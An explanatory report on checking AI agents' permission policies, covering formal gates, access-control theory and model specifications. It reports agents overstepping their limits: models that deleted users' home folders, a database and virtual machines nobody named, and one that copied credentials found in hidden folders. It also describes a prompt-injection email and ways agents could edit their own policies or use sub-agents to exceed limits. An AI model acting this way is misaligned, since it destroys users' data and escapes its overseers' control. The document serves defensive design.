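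Checking whether a revision preserves every workflow took about a tenth of a second. Checking safety can take much longer, because the tool may have to search for forbidden traces. In the team's main test case, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice, at most once. Raising the limit to two on either address lookups or sends preserves every workflow. A second lookup lets the agent confirm the address, but a second send breaks the task's limit of one.

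The search tries every sequence of calls, tool results and approvals up to a chosen number of events. With four or five events it found nothing forbidden, but it also found no successful delivery, so that result was uninformative. With six events it visited 66,575 states in 0.8 seconds, and with eight it visited about 12.3 million in 154 seconds. The two extra events multiplied the number of states by about 185, and at that rate a search of up to ten events would take about eight hours.

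The certificates also assume that calls run one at a time. If two refund requests reach a badly built gate together, it may accept the same grant for both. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested a store of single-use grants for this fault. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 concurrent attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. The test covered a small prototype and is not a proof, but it indicates that engineers can build a gate that meets the assumption.

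### Permissions in a changing environment

A permission can also depend on facts that change for reasons other than earlier calls. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi's *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* compares two policies for a conference that reviews papers. Under the first, reviewers may review the papers assigned to them and may read a paper's scores once they have reviewed it. Under the second, they may do either only if they have no conflict of interest with that paper. If the chair learns of a conflict after a reviewer has submitted a review, the first policy still lets that reviewer read the scores, and this is easy to miss when reading the policy.

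Their analysis describes the environment as a *state machine*, a map of possible situations and the events that lead from one to another. It deletes every event that the policy refuses and then checks the situations that remain reachable. For a fixed question, such as whether an author can ever read scores, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the map. The answer is reliable only if the map includes every relevant situation that the real application can reach.

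Dougherty and colleagues compare two policies by looking only at situations reachable under the old one. If the new policy permits everything there that the old one permitted, and denies nothing more, then every situation reachable before remains reachable. The proof goes step by step, like the simulation above. In this model a policy only filters events, so a more permissive version cannot block a later step. With grants, the policy also determines what each call uses up, so widening a permission can prevent the agent from completing a workflow it could complete before.

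### Proving that a policy never admits a bad trace

Agenra's search covers only a limited number of events, but a proof can sometimes cover any number. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for programming agents that tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. The gate allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the inventory over the report gave the report the inventory's label.

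The labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The agent's context, meaning the text the model works from, carries the highest label of anything that has entered it. The team proved that Secret data never enters the context if none was there at the start. Data can enter only when the agent reads a file or receives data from the network, and the policy refuses both actions if the data is Secret. The context's label therefore stays at Sensitive or below after any number of allowed actions.

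An *invariant* is a property that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed action. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules, for any starting labels and traces of any length. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. After an edit, someone generally has to prove the invariants again, but the policy language makes this unnecessary in some cases. For example, adding rules cannot reverse a denial by an existing rule.

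Tether's proofs cover safety, but not whether an agent can still finish its work. The team measured that by replaying recorded sessions, and the gate blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones. The proofs also use a simplified set of 11 kinds of action. The team tested the program that translates real commands into those actions but did not prove it correct.

### Sorting changes into narrowing and widening

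Some systems change the policy while the agent is working. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, so a language model proposes a new policy that adds the necessary tools. A solver compares the two policies and finds newly allowed calls, which makes the update an *expansion* that needs approval. Once the agent knows that the user's Slack name is alice, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. This update is a *narrowing*, so it takes effect automatically.

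One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Even if the instruction leads the model to propose a permission to send email, the solver will classify the update as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The permitted set can therefore never grow without approval. This holds only if updates that add one call and remove another also count as expansions. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks of this kind, 6% of updates needed approval. Progent can also approve all expansions automatically, in which case the classification gives no protection.

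Progent compares the sets of single calls that two policies allow, which suits rules about tool names and arguments. It would misclassify the deletion example, where the widened policy lets the agent delete A twice but allows the same single calls as the old one. The edit would count as a narrowing and take effect without approval. Progent also treats every narrowing as safe, but removing a permission can stop a task halfway.

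### When actions can change the permissions

In many systems, users' actions change permissions. For example, the owner of a file can share it, and the recipient may be able to share it further. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a program could predict who might eventually gain access through such sharing.

Harrison and colleagues modelled permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program, which they called a subject, and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. *Commands* change the table. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs basic operations such as adding or removing a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing might check that Sam owns a file and then add "read" to Joe's cell for it. They wanted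 to know whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, could *leak* a given right, meaning add it to a cell that lacked it. They proved that this is undecidable in general, so no program can answer correctly for every system of commands.

The proof relies on Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Each has a tape of cells containing symbols, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a current state. Given the state and the symbol being read, fixed rules determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Mathematicians already knew that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter a given final state.

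Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission system that imitates any such machine:

- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell.
- The subject at the head's position also holds a right that represents the machine's state.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command.

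Suppose the machine is in state q, reads X in cell 2, and must write Y, move left and enter state p. The command checks that subject 1 owns subject 2 and that subject 2 holds q and X over itself. It then removes q and X, and gives subject 2 the right Y and subject 1 the right p. If the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any point, so the table goes through the same computation as the machine. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

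The theorem still allows a proof that a particular system is safe. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li describe a system in which Alice owns a file and the only command that grants "read" requires the owner to have "read" already. Nobody has "read" at the start, so nobody can get it, no matter how many commands run. This is an invariant argument, like Tether's.

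Tripunitara and Li also found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither in the proof of the main theorem. They showed that the result extends to the more natural question of whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right to a given object.

### Cases that a program can decide

Prediction becomes possible again if the commands are restricted enough. Harrison and colleagues showed that a program can always detect leaks if each command performs only one basic operation. The problem is then NP-complete, and the restriction is unrealistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size and a program can in principle explore all its states. That version is PSPACE-complete, like comparing AWS policies with wildcards. According to the O'Reilly textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton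 and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which the time needed to detect leaks grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Companies often give permissions to roles, such as accountant or auditor, and let administrators decide who has which role. *MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which Bob works in both accounting and auditing. An administrator may add someone to finance only if that person is in accounting and not in auditing, presumably to keep finance and auditing apart. But the rules also let the administrator remove Bob from auditing, add him to finance and then put him back into auditing, since joining auditing has no conditions. Bob is then in both finance and auditing.

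The tool MOHAWK finds such sequences. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, but MOHAWK can handle large realistic policies by setting aside roles that are probably irrelevant and restoring them if necessary. It also calculates a number of steps within which any error must appear, so a search that reaches that number without finding an error proves there is none. Gupta, Stoller and Xu's *Abductive Analysis of Administrative Policies in Rule-based Access Control* presents an algorithm for policies where the analyst doesn't know all the starting facts. The algorithm works out which starting facts would let a group of users together obtain a given permission.

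### Agents that edit their own permissions

Suppose a programming agent's permission policy is a file in the project it works on, and the agent may write to any project file. It can then replace the policy with a single call, and after that the gate allows whatever the new file allows. Comparing two versions of the file before release is of little use, because the agent may soon replace whichever version is released.

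The forecast is harder if the agent has only limited control. Suppose it can switch 30 predefined rules on or off, but whether it can switch each one depends on the others. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible policies. Because that number is finite, an algorithm can always determine whether the agent can reach a policy that allows payments, and a tool like MOHAWK might do so quickly. But the time needed could grow exponentially as developers add rules.

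Many agents can also start *sub-agents*, which are other running instances of a model that handle part of the task with their own instructions and tools. Harrison and colleagues' proof relies on commands that create new subjects and pass on rights under conditions. If an agent can create any number of sub-agents, and the rules for passing on rights are flexible enough, no program can predict in every case whether some sub-agent will be able to issue payments. Capping the number of sub-agents makes the question decidable, though it may still be hard to answer.

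A simple restriction avoids the difficulty. If a sub-agent can receive only rights that its parent holds, and no agent can gain rights in any other way, then no sub-agent will ever hold a right that the original agent lacked, regardless of the number of sub-agents or generations.

Usage limits also need a rule for sub-agents. If every sub-agent starts with a fresh count, an agent with four sub-agents can issue five refunds under a limit of one, with each of the five staying within its own limit. A single count shared by the whole task would prevent this. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove more generally that agents that are safe individually can behave unsafely as a group.

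The guarantees of Agenra and Tether assume that the agent cannot alter the policy or the gate. If an agent needs to adjust its own permissions, developers can split the policy into a fixed layer and an adjustable one and require both to allow each action. Wu and colleagues specify a fixed layer as a root policy that later policies cannot weaken, and Tether lets a policy name others that it must always satisfy. The agent then cannot exceed the limits of the fixed layer, whatever it writes into the adjustable one, so an analyst can forecast the worst case from the fixed layer alone.

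The fixed layer must also protect the file that contains it. One of Tether's seven invariants is that no allowed trace of any length changes a protected system path unless that path is on an exemption list. Someone still has to put the permission file on the protected list and keep it off the exemption list.

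## What a permission check does not see

A solver can prove that the shop's policy forbids refunds of $500 or more. To conclude that the agent will never pay out $500 in one refund, the manager also has to assume four things:

1. Every action goes through the gate.
2. Each tool does only what its description declares.
3. The rule that the gate enforces is the rule that someone approved.
4. The harm is visible in the requests, so that a rule about requests can forbid it.

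The policy's text doesn't establish any of these. An edit elsewhere in the configuration can make any of them false, and comparing the old and new policies would show no difference.

### Actions that bypass the gate

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for running commands so it can compile sales reports. If the agent's computer also stores the password for the payment system, the agent can write a short program that pays a refund directly. The gate checks the call to the command tool but never receives a refund request.

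Settings in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can open a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the agent's commands to a *sandbox*. By default, sandboxed commands can change files only in the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Users can turn on network access and list approved websites, but only a separate feature, which is off by default, enforces the list. If a user turns on the network without that feature, commands can reach any address. A comparison of two versions of the list would then be accurate but irrelevant to where data can go.

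*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that withdrawing a permission does not cancel a request that a service has already received. If a refund request times out and the manager then bans refunds, the permission check will block a second attempt, but the payment system may still complete the first.

### Tools that do more than they declare

A permission check typically decides based on a tool's name and the values in the call. Whether the call is harmless depends on what the tool does, and the check's information about that often comes only from the developer's description. In Codex, tools from other companies can be labeled destructive. Calls to tools with this label always need approval, even if the tool is also described as read-only. If a tool deletes records but its developer left off the label, this safeguard does not apply.

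A tool's behaviour can also change after a developer registers it. Suppose the shop's order lookup starts sending each customer's address to an outside analytics firm. The tool's name and inputs stay the same, so the gate still allows the calls, although the policy forbids sharing customer data with outsiders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition. A signature can show who wrote the definition, but not whether it is accurate.

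The same survey proposes *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive them and what it may change in other systems. A gate could compare this list with the policy before each call. The gate may block legitimate work if the contract includes effects the tool cannot have, and may miss violations if the contract omits real ones. Someone therefore has to check the contract against the tool, and again whenever the tool changes.

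### Rules that lose their limits before enforcement

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example of a rule that is correct when the user approves it but too loose when a service enforces it. The user allows an agent to send one summary, S, to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential, a digital pass that the mail service accepts, but the credential gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly verifies that the credential is genuine, but the credential gives it no basis for refusing to send the summary to Bob.

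The survey states the condition for avoiding this as a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects that those controls allow. A mapping α restates each effect in the policy's own terms, for example by translating a particular network request into "send S to Bob". The restrictions survive if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. In other words, everything the controls let through must be something the policy permits. If there are two documents and two possible recipients, the policy in the example allows one of the four combinations and the credential allows all four, so the condition fails. A mail service that blocked everything would meet it, because the condition protects only the restrictions and not the agent's ability to work.

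A program can check the condition if the policy and the tool descriptions are written in a suitably limited language. The check also depends on the assumptions about the tools and the gate, namely that α includes every resource a call might touch and that no action bypasses the controls.

The policy that a permission check enforces may already differ from the rule the user intended. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. In six of them, users write what they want in ordinary language, and in another five, the system predicts the policy from context, such as the user's request. If a language model translates the user's words into a policy, an edit to that model's prompt can change the enforced rule even when the user's words stay the same. Many of the systems use formal policy languages, but none proves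 that its enforcement is correct. Asking the user about every action doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people often grant too much when they face too many prompts, according to research the paper cites.

### Leaks through steps that are each allowed

The last assumption fails if the harm comes from a combination of requests. The shop's agent may be allowed to read customer records, write summaries and post messages in a Slack channel that outside contractors can read. Each request is acceptable on its own, but together they can reveal a customer's home address to the contractors.

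Rules about such combinations are common. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for agents in public software projects and found rules about the order of actions, such as "do not commit before running tests", in 90% of the projects.

FAVA is a gate that checks these combinations. Like Tether, which tracks labelled data through a programming agent's session, it follows sensitive information from one step to the next. It records the task as a *permission graph*, in which each node is a step or a resource and each arrow shows that one depends on another. In the shop's case:

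- Step 1 reads a customer record, which carries the label "personal".
- Step 2 writes a summary from the record. The arrow from step 1 passes the label on.
- Step 3 would post the summary to Slack, so it receives the label too.

The policy forbids any step that carries the label "personal" from having permission to post to Slack. Step 3 needs that permission to run, and the arrows pass the label to it, so the solver finds that no assignment of permissions satisfies the policy. FAVA blocks the post and returns the path from step 1 to step 3 as a counterexample. Only a transformation that the policy lists as trusted, such as a redaction tool, can remove the label, so summarising the record does not.

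FAVA adds each new event to the graph and runs the solver again before any action with outside effects. A typical check takes less than a millisecond. Zhang and colleagues show that if the solver refuses an action, learning about more sensitive data cannot reverse the refusal.

Their guarantee covers only the graph, the policy and the proposed action. It assumes that every relevant effect passes through the gate, that tools never do more than their permissions allow, and that the translated policy and the list of trusted transformations are correct. Tracking data through a task makes harms spread over several requests somewhat easier to catch, but these assumptions remain. The guarantee also does not cover every *implicit flow*, in which information affects what the agent does without appearing in the result. For example, an agent that books a medical courier only for customers with a certain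 diagnosis reveals the diagnosis to the courier company, even if the booking never mentions it.

The larger practical weakness is that a language model has to build much of the graph from the text of the task. Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases, and it made 76 wrong decisions, blocking 69 legitimate actions and allowing 7 that it should have blocked. It stopped 99% of the forbidden actions, but on two of the benchmarks it allowed only 3 of the 72 legitimate ones. Those two benchmarks have 576 cases, mostly forbidden actions, and blocking everything would have matched FAVA's score on one and beaten it on the other. FAVA made no mistakes in the remaining 225 cases, but in 190 of them the benchmark supplied the evidence that marked the violations.

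Most of the errors came from misreading the task. FAVA blocked an apology because it quoted an offensive phrase that the user had supplied. In another case, the model missed a project's testing requirements and left them out of the graph, so the solver allowed the action. The prototype also treats all shell commands as one broad kind of action, and it doesn't model simultaneous calls or changes between the check and the action.

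### Actions that are allowed and unwanted

An action can also pass every check, do what its tool declares and still be something nobody wanted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that has to prepare a report. It could process the approved records on the user's computer, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans produce a good report. If the policy allows both, the gate will approve either one, even though the second discloses more data.

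Much more serious cases occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. According to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database, Matt Shumer, a developer, wrote that Sol, the most capable version, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Three days later Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted a database.

In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful" of reports. He said the deletions most commonly occurred in *full access mode*, without the sandbox or *auto-review*, in which a second model reviews risky actions. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

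The policy had forbidden nothing. OpenAI's documentation describes full access as having no sandbox and no approvals, and marks it "not recommended". A permission check would have correctly shown that the agent could delete any file the user could delete. But users who chose full access had not asked for their files to be deleted. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux said that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even in full access mode.

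Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. Under the default settings, Codex has to ask before it changes files outside the project and temporary folders, and the user's personal folder as a whole is normally outside them. Inside the project, the agent could still delete a day's unsaved work without asking, because auto-review examines only actions that already need approval.

A rule that inspects the text of commands can catch some of these mistakes. In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder. A gate could refuse any deletion that names `~/`. But `$HOME` can refer to a temporary folder or to the user's files, depending on the variable's value when the command runs, so the gate has to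 check that value too.

OpenAI later added such a check. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site The Decoder, Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. The company also fixed a way that full access could be turned on unintentionally, which suggests that some users may have been working under permissions they never meant to grant.

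### What OpenAI had measured beforehand

OpenAI had evidence of this tendency before the public reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes a test in which the model has to complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Two smaller versions scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead.

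OpenAI also simulated Sol's use as a programming agent inside the company, and a monitoring system graded Sol's actions from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low.

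Two incidents in the system card show why ordinary permission checks can miss such behaviour. In the first, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped programs running there and deleted working files. A general permission to manage virtual machines would allow this, although the user had approved deleting only the three named machines. In the second, a job could not read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to the machine running the job. If those credentials were valid, the cloud service would normally have accepted them.

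These measurements pointed in the right direction, but they did not predict deleted home folders. The overwrite test covered edits within a task, and OpenAI warned that its simulation did not directly measure safety outside the company. Even a low rate can produce many incidents when many people use a system.

OpenAI also observed that the problem can be worse when the system prompt emphasises persistence. It suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts was part of the cause. The system card does not report how much such prompts raise the rate, but the observation suggests that adding a line such as "keep going until the task is done" could make an agent more likely to delete something, even if its permissions stay the same.

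Changing the model can also lower the rate. OpenAI reported in its system card for the later GPT-6 Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests.

### An upper limit, but no rate

When the four assumptions hold, a permission policy sets an upper limit on the effects an agent can have. If each refund must be under $500 and each conversation can include only one, a shop with 1,000 conversations a day will refund less than $500,000 a day. Actual refunds might total $3,000 a day. If the manager adds "do everything you can to satisfy the customer" to the system prompt, that total might rise to $30,000, but the limit would still be $500,000.

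Such a limit is most useful when the worst case is tolerable. If the shop can afford to lose $20,000 a day, the manager can set that as the total for all conversations, with one shared count. No wording of the prompt can then push daily refunds above $20,000, and the manager does not need to know how often the agent will issue one. In full access mode, the worst case was losing every file the user could delete. To make a more useful forecast, users had to know how often the model would delete files by mistake, which the permission settings did not show.

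## Stating what behaviour is wanted when no list of rules is complete

Codex broke no permission rule when it deleted people's home folders, but its users had not wanted them deleted. To check the next change against what users want, a developer has to write down those wants as a specification. The form of the specification determines which questions about the change the developer can answer.

Most people agree with the instruction "Do not share sensitive information", but few could list everything it covers. Suppose the shop's manager wants the customer-service agent to follow it after every edit.

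### One instruction in four forms

| Form | How the instruction might read | Question about a change that it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on single requests | The agent may look up an order only if it belongs to the customer in the chat | Does the new policy allow any lookup that the old one refused? |
| Rule on traces | After reading a customer record, the agent may not post to a channel that outsiders can read | Can any sequence of allowed calls now end in such a post? |
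| Bound on a rate | At most 1 reply in 10,000 gives a customer's details to someone else | Does the rate stay below the bound? |
| Principles applied by a judge | Share personal details only with people the customer would expect to receive them | Does a judge find the new replies as acceptable as the old ones? |

A *rule on single requests* gives the firmest answers, because a solver can compare two versions of it over every possible request. But it can refer only to the parts of a request that code can read. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case that such a rule would miss. A user who has confided a pregnancy to ChatGPT later asks it to email colleagues about changing the restaurant. OpenAI wants the email to mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. An email that revealed the pregnancy would use the same tool and go to the same people. A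 rule could search the text for the word "pregnant", but it would let through a phrase such as "no raw fish until the baby comes".

A *rule on traces* can also depend on what happened earlier. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can require an approval before a transfer or keep a session's running total under a budget. For sensitive information, gates such as Tether and FAVA attach labels to data and follow them from step to step. The labels record where a text came from, which is a poor guide to what it reveals. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a birthday invitation for their friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model should propose ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. If the secret helped shape the invitation, the invitation should carry its label too, and a rule against sending labelled text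 would block the reply that OpenAI wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, calls a related difficulty *label explosion*. When a language model combines several sources, a tracking program can currently only assume that the output carries all their labels, so eventually every piece of data carries every label.

A *bound on a rate* accepts that a language model will sometimes fail and states how often is tolerable. Let *x* be a conversation drawn from a stated stream, *y* the agent's reply to it, and B(*x*, *y*) equal 1 if the reply gives a customer's details to someone else. The specification is then

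P(B(*x*, *y*) = 1) ≤ ε

where ε is 1/10,000 in the manager's version. If the agent sends 20,000 replies a month, the bound allows two disclosures a month on average. People can check it by sampling replies, with a margin of error, so it also suits edits to a prompt.

An average can hide a high failure rate in the cases that matter. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 replies go to people who ask about somebody else's order, and the agent gives the details away in two of them. It meets the bound even though it fails 1% of the time when the instruction matters. If fraudsters discover the shop and the 200 become 2,000, the same agent will make about 20 disclosures a month, ten times the limit. The bound also counts a leaked delivery date the same as a leaked diagnosis, unless the manager sets a separate bound for each. Someone still has to define B, with a rule or a judge.

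*Principles applied by a judge*, either a person or a second model that decides whether a reply fits them, cover cases that nobody foresaw. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy that the user has never told the model about. OpenAI considers it bad to ignore the allergy, but also bad to add an allergy note without asking, because that shares private information with a new restaurant. The good reply asks the user first. Somebody could write a rule for this case afterwards, but a judge who understands the principle can handle it the first time it comes up.

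A judge's verdict is weaker because it covers only the replies the judge reads, and another judge may disagree. If the judge is a model, editing its instructions can change its verdicts even when the agent stays the same.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic specify behaviour

OpenAI uses several of these forms in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it intends its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the document works. *Hard rules*, mostly prohibitions such as not helping to make a bomb, apply whatever a developer or user asks. *Defaults* apply until someone asks for something else. For grey areas, *decision rubrics* list considerations to weigh. For example, a model might weigh finishing quickly against avoiding irreversible actions and keeping its actions in proportion to the task. Short examples pair a good reply to a difficult request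 with a bad one. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the good reply sets out a plan and the bad one begins by demanding an ethical justification.

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) settles conflicts between instructions by ranking them at five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one, and within a level a later message overrides an earlier one. Users must explicitly override a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

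In the shop, the system prompt has developer authority, so a customer who writes "I'm her husband, tell me where the parcel is" cannot override the shop's instruction to protect other customers' details. The model still has to judge whether a delivery date counts as a detail, because the order of authority doesn't determine that.

OpenAI also asks its models to use judgement within the limits that users set. In an example that Clubic reports, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if the supplier's bank details change, a common sign of fraud. A gate that enforced only the $5,000 limit would let the payment through. A developer could add a rule about bank details, but the next fraud might show a different sign.

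The specification changes too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision in August that, among other things, removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. On 29 October the company reorganised the document around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), these are fidelity to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care. OpenAI also added a section on using context and dropped most of the detailed style guidance.

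thezvi compared the October text with the earlier version and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. One edit moved the principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Opus, a model made by Anthropic, judged that this changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. thezvi reported that opinion and regretted the edit anyway. If both versions had been Cedar policies, a solver could have settled whether they differed. For two versions of an English text, there are only better and worse readings.

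Anthropic trains its models using a document it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow published specifications, reports that the company uses it to embed traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. According to thezvi, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and the Spec's October revision if anything widened the difference.

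Changes are easier to check against specific rules than against broad descriptions of character. Two readers will usually agree on whether an email mentions a pregnancy, but less often on whether it shows good character. Detailed rules also have drawbacks. According to Clubic's summary, OpenAI thinks that models which apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, while models that secretly decide what a user really wants become paternalistic.

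### Finding the gaps in a written specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presents a way to find cases that model specifications leave unsettled. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each require a model to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, their responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found that some principles in the specifications contradict each other, some passages are too coarse to separate a better response from a worse one, and some wording is open to several interpretations.

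A developer can use disagreement in the same way on a small scale. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where her parcel is, and the driver has left it with a neighbour. Naming the neighbour would help the customer but reveal personal information. If the developer gives this conversation to eight models with the same system prompt, and four name the neighbour and four refuse, the prompt probably doesn't settle the case. The developer can then add a sentence about it before a real customer asks.

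The figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenarios to force a conflict. Models may also agree because they all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a specification is good. The study also found that model families differ systematically in which values they put first. If a company switches to a model from another family and keeps every instruction, behaviour is therefore likely to change most in situations the instructions don't cover.

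In March 2026 OpenAI released *Model Spec Evals*, a set of test scenarios that measures how well models comply with its Model Spec. It covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement across successive models, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies.

Even a model that scores well on such tests can behave differently from what its specification describes. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour it expects to reach within about three months, and acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully comply. *SpecEval* also reports significant gaps between what developers promise in their specifications and what their models do. A shop that builds on one of these models can learn the developer's intentions from the document, but still has to test its own agent.

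### From plain language to formal rules

A rule that a gate can enforce gives stronger assurance than a sentence that a model interprets, so developers try to turn such sentences into enforceable rules. An AWS service drafts Cedar policies from plain English, checks each draft against the descriptions of the available tools, and then uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions no request can meet.

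*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses *mutual entailment* as the criterion for a correct translation of a text into a formal policy. The policy must authorise exactly the actions that the text allows, in every state that the deployed system can reach.

No program can check this directly, because the text often gives no definite answer. Suppose the shop's rule is "never give a customer's phone number to outsiders", and a courier needs the number to deliver a parcel. One reader counts the courier as an outsider and another does not. A formal policy must either allow the call or refuse it, so it will contradict one of the readers until somebody decides what "outsider" means. "Sensitive" is even harder to define, because whether a fact is sensitive depends on who is asking and why. The paper argues that formal policy languages cannot express the meaning of such words.

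The paper concludes that any automatic check for agreement will itself be probabilistic, and it names three open problems. Developers would need to define terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted site" for each deployment. They might also have to restrict how people write the text to make the check reliable. And a translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can diverge from the text.

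### AutoCedar's write-and-check loop

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, present a system that settles doubtful readings before anyone writes the policy. In their main example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream released tracks, and the app refuses everything else. The system works in four steps:

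1. A language model proposes a vocabulary for the policy, such as users, tracks and albums. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each piece.
2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it constrains and writes a short Cedar condition for it. The reviewer approves the map and each condition.
3. An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into *floors*, which are requests that the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which are limits on what it may allow.
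4. The model writes the full policy, and a solver compares it with every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the system tells the model whether to tighten or loosen the policy and, if there is one, shows it a counterexample. The model has 20 attempts by default.

To demonstrate a failure, the researchers removed the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the system told the model to tighten the policy. In a real run on the requirements of a conference system, the first draft was too strict and stopped a reviewer from reading their own review. The system told the model to loosen the policy, and the second draft passed all 79 checks.

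The feedback helps. On 100 tasks with ready-made floors and ceilings, the model satisfied every check in 85 when it wrote the policy once from the requirements, in 94 when it could see the solver's raw output and try again, and in all 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback.

Those tasks test whether a model can meet a target, and a separate experiment tested whether the target was right. Vatsa and colleagues prepared 200 cases, each with a requirement in English and a correct policy that neither method, AutoCedar or direct generation, could see. With the same language model, AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases, and direct generation in 132.

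Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy passed all the solver's checks against its floors and ceilings but still differed from the correct policy, because at least one of those bounds was wrong. Sixteen had a floor that required access the correct policy denies, two had a ceiling that ruled out access the correct policy allows, and one had both faults.

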